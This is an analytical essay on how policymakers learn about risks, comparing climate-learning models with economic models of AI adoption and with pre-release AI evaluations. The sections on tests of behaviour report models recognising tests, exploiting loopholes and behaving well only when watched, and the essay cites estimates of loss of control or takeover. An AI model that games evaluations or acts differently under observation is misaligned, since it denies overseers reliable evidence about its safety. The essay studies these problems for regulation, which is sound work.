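van Wijnbergen and Willems (2014), in *Optimal Learning on Climate Change*, turn the argument round. They address climate sceptics, by whom they mean people who are unsure whether human emissions or natural causes such as the sun are driving the warming. Sceptics of this kind often say that governments should not spend money on cuts until the cause is known. Van Wijnbergen and Willems reply that a deliberate change in emissions is a way of finding out, and that a cut is a better experiment than an increase.

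In their model, warming per period is α if the natural explanation is right and βc if the human explanation is right, where c is emissions. Weather adds noise of up to ε in either direction. The chance of learning the truth in one period is the gap between the two predictions divided by the full width of the noise, or |α − βc| ÷ 2ε, up to a maximum of one.

Suppose that the human and natural explanations of warming both predict 0.3°C at current emissions, and that weather can shift the outcome by 0.1°C either way. Measuring the temperature then can't show which explanation is right. If governments cut emissions by a third, the human explanation predicts 0.2°C while the natural one still predicts 0.3°C, and the chance of learning which is right is 50 percent. With a cut of two-thirds, it is certain. Raising emissions by a third would also give a 50 percent chance, but governments couldn't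 remove the added gas afterward, while they could reverse a cut if emissions turned out to be harmless.

The paper compares three sceptics who differ only in how they think about learning. The first ignores it and takes the usual sceptical position, emitting more than someone convinced that humans cause climate change would. The second expects to learn at a fixed rate (passive learning) and emits less than the first. The third knows that the rate depends on emissions (active learning) and emits still less. The third sceptic may want lower emissions than the convinced person, depending on how noisy the weather is and how valuable the answer is.

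Surprisingly, the second sceptic's restraint in the model comes entirely from the case in which warming proves natural, because the fuel saved earlier is then safe to burn.

The argument depends on the assumption that current emissions are uninformative, which Van Wijnbergen and Willems take from the sceptics, who say that the human effect is too small to distinguish from natural variation. Anyone who thinks the existing record settles the question doesn't need the experiment. The test is also slow, because attributing a change in the temperature trend takes about 15 years of data. Each country would like others to pay for an experiment whose results everyone can use, although one country's example may encourage others to join.

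Acid rain is a precedent for learning about a risk by acting to reduce it. In the 1960s Norwegians found that more and more of their lakes and streams were acidic, and they argued fiercely over whether people were responsible. Governments made deep cuts in sulfur emissions anyway. Several years later the acidity had fallen, which persuaded even former sceptics that people had caused it.

### Paying for better observation

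Changing emissions is an expensive way to learn, because it also affects the whole economy. Hwang and colleagues therefore let their planner choose separately how much to spend on instruments that measure global temperature. The planner spends about $340 billion in the first year, compared with actual spending of about $450 million in 2005.

The exact figure of $340 billion deserves little weight because it depends on a limit chosen for the model, which stops the planner from spending more once measurement error falls below a set level. A limit ten times looser gives $34 billion, and one ten times tighter gives $3.4 trillion. A safer conclusion is that the world spends far less on observation than would be worthwhile.

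Even so, the spending speeds up learning only modestly, with uncertainty about climate sensitivity falling by half in 45 years instead of 51. The gain is small because measurement error accounts for only about a third of the random variation in recorded temperatures. The rest is real weather, which better measurement can't remove. Faster learning lowers the best carbon tax somewhat, as in Kelly and Tan's model, because there is less uncertainty to insure against.

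The value of information also depends on what a government would do with it. Hwang and colleagues cite earlier estimates of about $10 billion for information about climate sensitivity, rising to $800 billion if warming must stay below 2.5°C, because a mistaken estimate near that limit could lead the world to exceed it. They also mention some research finding that uncertainty helps countries cooperate on international agreements, so better information could tempt those that expect to suffer least to leave the effort to others.

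### An intervention that slows learning

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet directly, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Nobody knows exactly how well it would work. Kelly and colleagues find that testing it with a small programme covering the whole planet would slow learning about both geoengineering and the climate.

The planner in Kelly and colleagues' model uses a single global temperature to estimate both how strongly the climate amplifies warming and how strongly geoengineering particles cool the planet. A modest geoengineering programme pushes the temperature back towards normal, leaving a smaller change that random weather hides more easily. Kelly and colleagues call this the signal strength effect. They also describe a noise amplification effect. A surprisingly warm year could be due to chance weather or a sensitive climate, and geoengineering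 adds a third possibility, that the particles worked less well than expected. The planner therefore learns less about the climate from the same reading.

A very large geoengineering programme would cool the planet so much that weather could not explain the change. But adding particles starts to improve knowledge of how well they work only when the programme already uses about 37 million tonnes of sulfur, nearly twice the amount the paper gives for the eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Improving knowledge of the climate's own response would take about fifteen times that amount. The best programme in the model starts at less than half a million tonnes and never reaches the lower threshold. The planner still uses some geoengineering for its cooling, even though it slows learning.

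Two assumptions are important here. First, the planner cannot directly measure how much sunlight the particles block, and must infer it from the temperature. A planner who could measure it would learn the particles' effectiveness immediately. Second, a higher initial estimate of one unknown goes with a higher initial estimate of the other. If the two were unrelated, the planner would learn something about the particles' effectiveness from even a small programme. The model also leaves out laboratory work and local field trials, so it gives no reason to avoid them.

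### What carries over to AI

Webster's condition largely applies to AI rules too. The prospect of better evidence could be a reason to postpone creating a new licensing agency or releasing an open-weight model, but it is not a reason to postpone a reporting duty that expires after two years, because that duty has little effect on next year's costs or harms.

The geoengineering result also has a close parallel in AI regulation. Suppose a developer adds a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and reported misuse stays low. The regulator cannot tell from this alone whether the model is harmless or the filter works, and may conclude too early that the filter is unnecessary. The regulator could distinguish the two if the developer recorded how many requests the filter blocks and testers occasionally tried the model without it. The planner in Kelly and colleagues' study lacked this kind of measurement.

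Kelly and Tan's planner can rule out the worst cases early, but it is much less clear that AI regulators could. In the model, a single number determines both mild and extreme warming, so an ordinary year is evidence about both. No comparable number connects a chatbot's everyday mistakes with its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, so regulators would learn little about that ability from several years of harmless office use. Some harms may also begin long before anyone can see them.

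AI has no equivalent of the global temperature record either. A regulator would have to combine test scores, accident reports, court cases and surveys, which measure different things and often cover different products. Climate sensitivity will be roughly the same in 2050 as it is today, so each year's temperature reading adds to the evidence from earlier years. But AI developers replace their leading models within months, and evidence about an old model may not apply to its successor, so more years of observation will not necessarily give a regulator a better estimate of the risk.

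AI deployment can change much faster than the stock of carbon in the atmosphere. A year of complete abatement hardly affects what climate scientists learn, but a developer can double the number of people using a feature, or withdraw it, within days. Rules on deployment can therefore affect the pace of learning more than climate policy can. This strengthens the objection that strict rules block learning, but it also makes small experiments more attractive, since some would give results in weeks instead of 15 years. The same speed leaves less time to correct mistakes, and in Kelly and Tan's model the planner loses relatively little by waiting for evidence because mistakes can be corrected.

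The climate models also assume that the planner sees all the available evidence. Weather obscures the signal at random, so the errors tend to cancel out as the record gets longer. But if AI developers publish reassuring results and withhold worrying ones, the errors all make AI look safer than it is, and a longer record would make a regulator more confident in a wrong conclusion.

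## Economic models of AI adoption with learning

AI has no equivalent of climate sensitivity, so economists who model its adoption have to choose a learning process, and their results depend heavily on that choice. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns simply because time passes, whereas Gans assumes that it learns only by using AI. All three ask how quickly a planner who cares about everyone should let the technology spread when it may turn out to be harmful.

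### Learning as time passes

In Acemoglu and Lensman's 2024 model, each of an economy's many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a "disaster". Their examples are mass unemployment, AI-aided cyberattacks and disinformation that damages democracy. After a disaster, some sectors that use the new technology cannot switch back. Schools, for instance, may be unable to get rid of chatbots even once it is clear that they harm learning.

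Let μ be the probability that there will ever be a disaster, and λ the yearly rate at which it arrives if there is going to be one. While nothing happens, the planner's belief changes according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

The equation is easier to follow in odds, μ ÷ (1 − μ), which fall at the constant rate λ. In the main example, μ starts at 20 percent, or odds of 0.25, and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, the odds are 0.25 × e⁻¹, or about 0.092, and μ is about 8.4 percent. The learning is passive because the equation does not include the number of sectors using the technology.

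The planner moves a sector to the new technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from a disaster. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, the condition is

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O ÷ (ρ − g_O) + (d − 1) × Q_N ÷ (ρ − g_N)].

Q_N and Q_O are a sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, g_N and g_O are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back, and d is the yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of the new technology's output. The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλ is the current yearly chance of a disaster, and the bracket is what a trapped sector would lose for ever, which is everything the old technology would have produced plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

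The planner therefore adopts the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. It extends adoption to more dangerous sectors as it comes to believe a disaster is less likely and as the new technology's advantage over the old one grows.

In the example, the two technologies start out equally good, the old one grows by 2 percent a year, and the discount rate is 4 percent. Half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times output. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting belief at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because they also want to cover lesser harms. The table gives the best share of sectors on the new technology, calculated from the condition above, for each of the two growth rates they consider.

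| Years without a disaster | Belief that one will come | Share adopting, 2.6% growth | Share adopting, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8.4% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.3% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3.3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2.0% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

Full adoption takes about 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. These figures depend heavily on how quickly the evidence arrives and are not forecasts. If any harm became apparent after two years on average instead of 20, full adoption would take 11 to 13 years in both cases.

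### Why faster growth can slow adoption

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, partly because damage is proportional to the technology's capability and so grows faster too. A sector that cannot switch back suffers this growing damage forever. At a discount rate of 4 percent, each unit of initial yearly net damage has a present value of about 71 (1 ÷ 0.014) if growth is 2.6 percent a year, and 500 (1 ÷ 0.002) if growth is 3.8 percent.

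The other reason is that when a technology grows almost as fast as the planner discounts the future, most of its value comes much later, so a delay of a few years gives up only a small part of it.

The effect takes time to appear. In the example, the faster-growing technology enters its first sectors after about 9 years and the slower one after about 18, because the faster one becomes worth using sooner. The faster one falls behind only after about 22 years.

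The result also depends on how large the damage is and whether it grows as the technology improves. If a technology's damage is smaller than its output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) also solve a version in their *Online Appendix* in which the damage stays constant while the technology improves. Faster growth speeds up adoption in that version too, and adoption is much quicker overall. They argue that many of the dangers people expect from AI would grow with its capabilities. This is plausible for cyberattacks, but less obvious for students who stop writing their own essays, since a mediocre chatbot may be good enough to write them.

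The results also depend on the discount rate, which in the example is only 0.2 percentage points above the faster growth rate. This small gap makes the present value of the damage so large. At a discount rate of 5 percent, the faster-growing technology would reach full adoption first, after about 32 years, compared with 36 for the slower-growing one. The finding that adoption should be gradual still holds at this rate, but the one about growth doesn't.

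### Firms, taxes and the sandbox

Firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. In one illustration, the damage to the firm is the square root of the damage to society, so a sector that would do five units of damage bears about 2.2 of them. Firms then complete adoption of the slower-growing technology after about 31 years, compared with about 43 for the planner, and of the faster-growing one after about 40 years, compared with about 59.

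A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government can set a separate rate for each sector. A single rate can delay adoption but cannot change the order in which sectors adopt. That order may be badly wrong, because the firms with the least to lose may do the most harm. AI-made disinformation, for instance, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. In the extreme case, where the most harmful sectors are always those with the least to lose, the best single rate makes every sector wait and then adopt on the same date.

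Acemoglu and Lensman consider what they call a regulatory sandbox. Sectors whose potential damage is below a threshold may use the new technology freely, and the rest may not use it until a set date. They prove that if firms in every sector bear less than the full damage, some combination of threshold and date is better than no regulation. The best date balances sectors that would otherwise start too early against those the rule holds back too long.

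This sandbox works by making the most dangerous sectors wait. Unlike the usual sandbox, which is a supervised trial, it produces no learning from the sectors inside it, because everybody learns at the same rate wherever the technology is in use. The regulator must know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, and Acemoglu and Lensman cite the European Union's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk, as evidence that regulators can make such judgments.

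### Learning only from use

Gans's model has two periods. In each, the planner chooses how widely people use AI, from 0 (nobody) to 1 (full adoption). Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The prior probability that AI is harmful is μ, and the planner weights the second period by a discount factor β. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out before the second period equals the first-period level of adoption, x, so full adoption in the first period is certain to show whether AI is harmful.

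With b = 1, d = 4 and β = 0.9, and without learning, the planner should adopt AI only if its expected value, 1 − 4μ, is positive, so the prior μ must be below 0.25.

Now let the planner learn, and suppose that adoption is reversible. Full adoption in the first period is worth b − μd immediately. In the second period the planner keeps AI only if it has proved harmless, which is worth β(1 − μ)b. The total is positive when

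μ < (1 + β)b ÷ (d + βb) = 1.9 ÷ 4.9, or about 0.388.

If the prior probability that AI is harmful is 0.3, for example, the first period brings an expected loss of 0.2. The 70 percent chance that AI then turns out to be harmless is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the trial has a net value of 0.43. A planner who ignored learning would not allow the trial. Partial adoption is never best here, because each extra user adds the same expected loss and the same chance of finding out whether AI is harmful.

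Gans notes that preparations that reduce the damage, such as better social security for displaced workers, make learning less valuable. With a prior of 0.2, avoiding the second-period damage is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × (4 − 1) = 0.54. If preparation cuts the damage from 4 to 2, this value falls to 0.18. Adoption as a whole still becomes more attractive, because AI would do less damage in the first period too.

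### When adoption cannot be undone

Suppose instead that the second-period level of adoption can't be lower than the first. Wider use still teaches the planner more, but if the news is bad, everyone who has already adopted AI is stuck with it. The total value, assuming that the planner moves to full adoption after a period without bad news, is

x(b − μd) + β[(1 − μ)b − μ(d − b)(1 − x + x²)].

The term 1 − x + x² measures the harm in the second period if AI is harmful. With probability 1 − x the planner doesn't find out and adopts fully. With probability x the planner does find out, but a share x of adoption remains, which gives x². The sum is smallest at x = ½, so a planner interested only in limiting second-period harm would choose half adoption. The first-period benefit or loss moves the best level away from that:

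x = ½ + (b − μd) ÷ [2βμ(d − b)].

With the same numbers, full adoption is best up to a prior of about 0.149. The best level of adoption is about 0.69 at a prior of 0.2 and exactly 0.5 at 0.25. It falls to about 0.41 at a prior of about 0.286, and above that prior the best level is zero.

It drops to zero because the planner learns too little from a very small release. With a prior of 0.28, a release to 10 percent of users would leave the planner too worried to expand even if no harm appeared, so the planner would have taken the risk for nothing. At that prior, only releases between about 24 and 61 percent of full scale are better than no release. In the Project Syndicate commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans recommends small-scale experiments over a pause in development. In the model, an experiment has to be large enough for a good result to change the decision.

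The formulas in Gans's 2024 draft contain errors, so the limits here come from solving its model again. The draft's formulas would give a limit of 0.61 instead of 0.388 with reversible adoption, and an upper limit of 0.33 instead of 0.286 with irreversible adoption. At a prior of 0.2, they would recommend a first-period adoption level of 0.94 instead of 0.69. The errors do not affect the general conclusions. Gans's published 2025 version also concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, and that the effect is stronger if adoption is reversible.

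### Comparing the two kinds of learning

Gans also adds Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption to the two-period model, calling it "lab learning". If AI is harmful, a laboratory discovers this before the second period with a fixed probability, however many people use AI. When adoption is reversible, lab learning does not affect the first period, because the planner will have the laboratory's result in any case and can act on it later.

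When adoption is irreversible, the chance to learn in the laboratory gives the planner a reason to wait. If the laboratory has a 50 percent chance of discovering the harm, the planner should adopt fully in the first period only if the prior probability of harm is at most about 0.187, and otherwise wait. If the laboratory finds nothing, the planner should adopt fully in the second period for any prior up to 0.4.

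The table combines Gans's comparison with these limits. "Optimistic" means a prior below 0.25 and "pessimistic" a prior above it. "Faster" and "slower" describe first-period adoption relative to what the planner would choose without learning.

| Source of learning | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| None | Full adoption up to 0.25 | Full adoption up to 0.25 |
| Use of AI | Faster: full adoption up to 0.388 | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic: full adoption up to 0.149, partial up to 0.286 |
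| Laboratory (50% chance of finding harm) | No change: full adoption up to 0.25 | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic: full adoption up to 0.187 |

The labels are slightly too general. When adoption is irreversible, an optimist with a prior below 0.149 adopts fully with or without learning, and a pessimist with a prior above 0.286 does not adopt at all.

With a prior of 0.2, the planner adopts AI fully at once if there is no learning or if adoption is reversible. If adoption is irreversible, the best level of adoption depends on the source of evidence. It is 0.69 if only use reveals harm, and zero if a laboratory is the only source and has more than a 37 percent chance of finding the harm. Planners who agree about the danger, benefit and irreversibility of AI could therefore choose very different policies if they disagree about what a laboratory can find.

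### How well the assumptions hold

Acemoglu and Lensman say they made learning independent of adoption for simplicity, and defend this as reasonable because people can gradually recognise many misuses of a technology without widespread adoption. But in their example, nobody uses the slower-growing technology for the first 18 years, while the believed probability of a disaster falls from 20 to about 9 percent. If learning required even a little use, that probability would still be 20 percent. They concede that early adoption may speed up learning or increase the risks, and that this could justify trying the technology in a few sectors first. In the 2023 working paper, they add that a sector may need to learn for itself how to use the technology safely.

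Gans argues that laboratory testing works where test conditions resemble real use, as with medicines and building materials, but works less well when people change their behaviour in response to AI. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a plain-language summary of Gans's article, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. Disinformation and mass unemployment are also two of Acemoglu and Lensman's three main examples of damage, so their assumption best fits the third, cyberattacks.

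Gans's assumption that full adoption always reveals any harm to the planner by the end of the first period is also too strong. If full adoption gives the planner only a 50 percent chance of finding out, the limit with reversible adoption falls from 0.388 to 0.304. With a 20 percent chance, it falls to 0.269, just above the 0.25 that applies without learning. The chance could be low because the harm takes years to appear, or because the developer notices it and the regulator does not. In either case, most of the argument for faster adoption disappears, while the first-period damage stays the same.

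Withdrawal must also be possible in practice. Gans argues that a regulator can use what it learns only if there is something safer to switch to, and that competition tends to concentrate developers on a few designs. Nuclear power is a precedent, since military needs shaped early reactor choices and the industry later found it hard to switch designs. Gans suggests public funding for alternative designs even while one dominates.

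Economic Policy's summary goes further than the model in saying that there is now "no reason to delay" for harms that only real use can reveal. But it adds that the argument is weaker if adoption is irreversible. In that case, a planner with a prior of 0.2 should hold back about 30 percent of first-period adoption because there is something to learn.

Regulators will normally have both kinds of evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo combine the two in one model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies limited beta testing before release, which falls somewhere between laboratory testing and full market release.

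### When knowledge has to be paid for

Learning has no downside for the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, and in Gans's its only downside is the harm that AI does. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an AI developer gains knowledge by devoting computing power to safety research, and this knowledge makes AI less dangerous rather than revealing whether it is dangerous. The danger is that people permanently lose control of AI. In the main scenario, the probability of this is 75 percent if development runs at full speed for 18 months. That figure is a judgment taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which has proposed ways of slowing AI development.

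A regulator in this model wants to promise that the monthly risk will never exceed a ceiling and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, since a rival might otherwise catch up. Without protection, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research must halve the risk almost six times. If the developer devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development can last at most 30 months, so the regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, and nobody has measured its productivity.

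The paper's main policy is for the developer to put all its computing power into safety research for some months, then follow the development path it would have followed anyway. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, which reduces the loss from waiting. A developer that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computing power, instead of half, to reach each stage exactly a year late, which leaves more for safety research. If safety research is as productive as assumed, the version of this policy with the smallest loss to customers begins with 7.5 months of safety research, and customers lose 4.1 percent of the value of five years' service.

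In this model, if the developer pauses development but does no safety research, later systems will be just as dangerous when they arrive, and people will spend the extra months exposed to the current system.

### What follows for the timing of rules

Acemoglu and Lensman study the pace of adoption, as does Gans, but neither paper covers when a legislature should act. The planners in these models control adoption directly, while a real government influences it through rules, which it needs only where firms would choose a different pace from the planner's. Gans says that the paper concerns the goal of policy and not the case for intervention.

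Acemoglu and Lensman's model gives little support to waiting for evidence before regulating, because uncertainty is the reason for restricting adoption and restriction does not slow learning. Their ideal tax for a sector is proportional to μ × Q_N, the chance of a disaster times the technology's capability. In their example, the tax's growth rate, g_N − λ(1 − μ), is negative from the first day for both technologies, so the government should set the tax highest at the start and reduce it as years pass without a disaster. The tax would make no difference in the model's first years, because no firm yet wants the new technology, but many real firms already use AI.

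Delay also reduces what a later rule can achieve. Half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back after a disaster, so a government that waits until then to act can help only the other half.

Gans's model better supports the case against early restrictions. If adoption is reversible, only use reveals harm, and the prior is between 0.25 and 0.388, a ban would be a mistake even though present evidence suggests that AI is harmful on balance. But the result depends on the planner seeing the harm and withdrawing the technology. A government relying on this result needs rules that require incident reports and let it order a withdrawal, and it needs them before the technology spreads. The model therefore supports postponing a ban but not postponing those rules.

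If adoption is irreversible and harm can be discovered only through use, the best policy is often a partial release. Firms that bear only part of the damage would release more than that, so the government would need to set a limit from the start, which it could relax after good news.

Gans adds that countries can learn from one another, which tempts each to let others go first. Suppose that two countries both have a prior of 0.3, that adoption is reversible and that AI would affect them in the same way. A country that tries AI gets an expected payoff of 0.43. A country that waits while the other tries it gets 0.63, because it avoids the first-period loss and sees the same result. If both wait, neither learns anything and both get zero. An international agreement could fix this by sharing the losses from the trial and requiring the country that runs it to publish what it finds. It would work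 less well if harm from the trial could cross the border.

Both models also leave out the cost of making and repealing rules, which was one reason for delay in the earlier two-period example. They can show that a limit should start early if it can be freely adjusted, but not whether a legislature should adopt one it may never be able to repeal.

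## Evidence from research and testing before release

In Gans's model, a planner who cannot reverse the adoption of AI should delay it if laboratory research is likely enough to find the harm beforehand. Nobody has measured this likelihood for real AI systems. It depends on the kind of harm, because the methods researchers use before release test for different things.

| Method | What researchers need | What they get | Question for a regulator |
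|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Tasks of known difficulty | How often the model succeeds | Can the model do something dangerous? |
| Tests of behaviour | Situations in which the model could misbehave | How often it does | Does the model keep to its rules when it could break them? |
| Trials with people | Volunteers, some of them given AI at random | The difference between the groups | Does the model let people do harm they could not do without it? |
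| Interpretability | Access to the model's internal activity | A partial account of how it reaches its answers | Will good behaviour in a test continue outside it? |
| Forecasting | Past trends and expert judgment | Probabilities | How soon will a rule be needed? |

### Capability tests

The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR collects software and research tasks and measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person time t, the model's chance of success is roughly

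1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β],

where β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. With h = 20 hours and β = 1, for example, a model would complete 80 percent of 5-hour tasks and 10 percent of 180-hour tasks. An employer would care more about the first figure. A regulator worried about hacking might care more about the second, because an attacker can keep trying.

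*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results for November. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

These measurements are getting harder to make because METR keeps running out of tasks that the best models fail. The set that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those. With so few long tasks, a few results can change an estimate a lot. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a law had applied to models with a horizon above 24 hours, nobody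 could have told from this estimate whether it covered Claude Opus 4.6.

METR's estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When it changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, although the models had not changed.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human task times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At the current pace, a 2.3-fold error equals a little over four months of progress. That matters a great deal to an agency deciding whether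 a particular model is over the limit, though hardly at all to a legislature that needs years to pass a law.

A longer horizon does not always mean a proportionate gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

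### From test scores to real work

METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, which is unusual in ordinary work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of press coverage, mentions that OpenAI's models do less well on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, for tasks models complete 80 percent of the time, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as those OpenAI sees in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

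If horizons in real work were also doubling every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would equal about 18 months of progress. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October, so the gap could last longer. But the 33-fold figure is less certain than the existence of a gap, because it compares company data with an extrapolation from other benchmark scores.

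METR has started to include tasks that require judgment. In one, a model designs a new AI evaluation and METR's researchers score the design. A year ago the models' designs were clearly not good enough, and those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are borderline. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like this to remain hard to establish.

Bengio and colleagues conclude more generally that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or how risky a model will be in practice. Tests can overestimate usefulness, because a model may do well on tidy test problems but badly in an office. They can also underestimate risk, because users may find a dangerous use that no tester thought of.

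### Tests of behaviour

A model can be capable without behaving badly, so researchers also put models in situations where they could lie, cheat or ignore an instruction, and count how often they do. These tests reveal common faults quickly, but detecting rare ones takes an enormous number of trials. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, a tester can be 95 percent confident that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs. To show with the same confidence that it misbehaves less than once in 10 million, the tester would need 30 million runs without misbehavior, in situations that resemble real use.

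Bengio and colleagues write that models have become more likely to tell tests apart from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

The earlier two-period example shows how much this weakens a test. If harmful AI had an 80 percent chance of revealing itself, a quiet period lowered the chance of harm from 25 to about 6 percent, and a clean result from an equally sensitive test would do the same. But if a harmful model recognises the test half the time and behaves well when it does, the test exposes it only 40 percent of the time, and a clean result lowers the chance of harm to just 17 percent. Once a harmful model recognises the test more than about 69 percent of the time, a clean result leaves the chance of harm above the 20 percent at which a rule becomes worthwhile. The test could still justify a rule by catching a harmful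 model, but the legislature would regulate even if the model passed.

### Trials with human participants

A model that answers questions about viruses correctly may still be of little help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a randomised trial that tested this with 153 novices in the summer of 2025. One group could use AI models, while the other could use the internet but not AI models. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

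AI made no clear difference to whether people could complete the core of the work. In the AI group, 5.2 percent succeeded, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but these differences could be due to chance. In growing cells, for example, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This means AI might have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

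This kind of trial comes closest to measuring the marginal risk that Casado wants lawmakers to understand before they act, but it is slow and expensive. Researchers would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this trial had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6 to 12 percent. The result also applies only to the models of mid-2025. At METR's current rate, time horizons have doubled about four times since the trial ended.

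### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study the activity inside a model instead of its answers. In principle this could solve the problem of models that recognise tests, since a researcher might see that a model had recognised the test, or was behaving well only because of it.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it had proved difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely. The team is therefore shifting from that goal to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in production. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

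A regulator could therefore treat a worrying result as a reason to investigate, but should not treat a reassuring one as enough to justify release.

### Forecasting

Forecasting is the most passive of the five methods because it requires no access to unreleased models. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, Cotra, who works at METR, forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra raised the estimate in case progress had accelerated. The forecast gave a 20 percent chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance of more than about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

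METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original guess. It comes from harder tasks, so it does not settle whether Cotra was right to be dissatisfied in March. But it suggests that a simple trend can help a legislature plan a year ahead, even when a single new model seems to have overturned that trend.

Forecasts of catastrophe are much less useful, because there are no past catastrophes to extrapolate from. Besides the AI Futures Project's 75 percent chance of losing control of AI, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a forecasting group's estimate of a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. The questions differ somewhat, but the range is wide enough to reverse the conclusion in the two-period example, where a permanent rule was better than waiting at probabilities above 31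 percent.

### Money, access and models to study

Laboratory research can continue without wide deployment, but it is not strictly passive learning, because somebody has to pay for it. METR has few measurements of how long people take to complete long tasks, partly because skilled people would have to spend days on each one. A biology trial large enough to give a clear answer would need hundreds of volunteers.

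Researchers also need access to models and to companies' internal data. When METR changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, in part because some were no longer publicly available. Even when evaluators have access to a company's internal data, others may not see the results. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

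More money may also buy less knowledge than lawmakers expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that half of what a developer normally learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because it comes from sources such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to safety. Doubling safety research's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent would then speed up learning by only 21 percent, and devoting all of it to safety would make learning 2.7 times as fast. Under these illustrative assumptions, a rule requiring developers to spend more on safety could produce disappointing results at first.

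When to regulate depends partly on which activity a rule would restrict. A limit on releasing models to the public would leave most laboratory research intact, so a legislature could impose one and still learn from that research. If it banned training more capable models, researchers would not have the systems they want to examine.

### Why research may teach more later

Some safety research may have to wait for stronger models. A method for detecting deception in today's systems may fail on systems that deceive in other ways, and researchers may learn more about a dangerous ability from a model that has it than from one that lacks it. Stronger models can also do some of the research.

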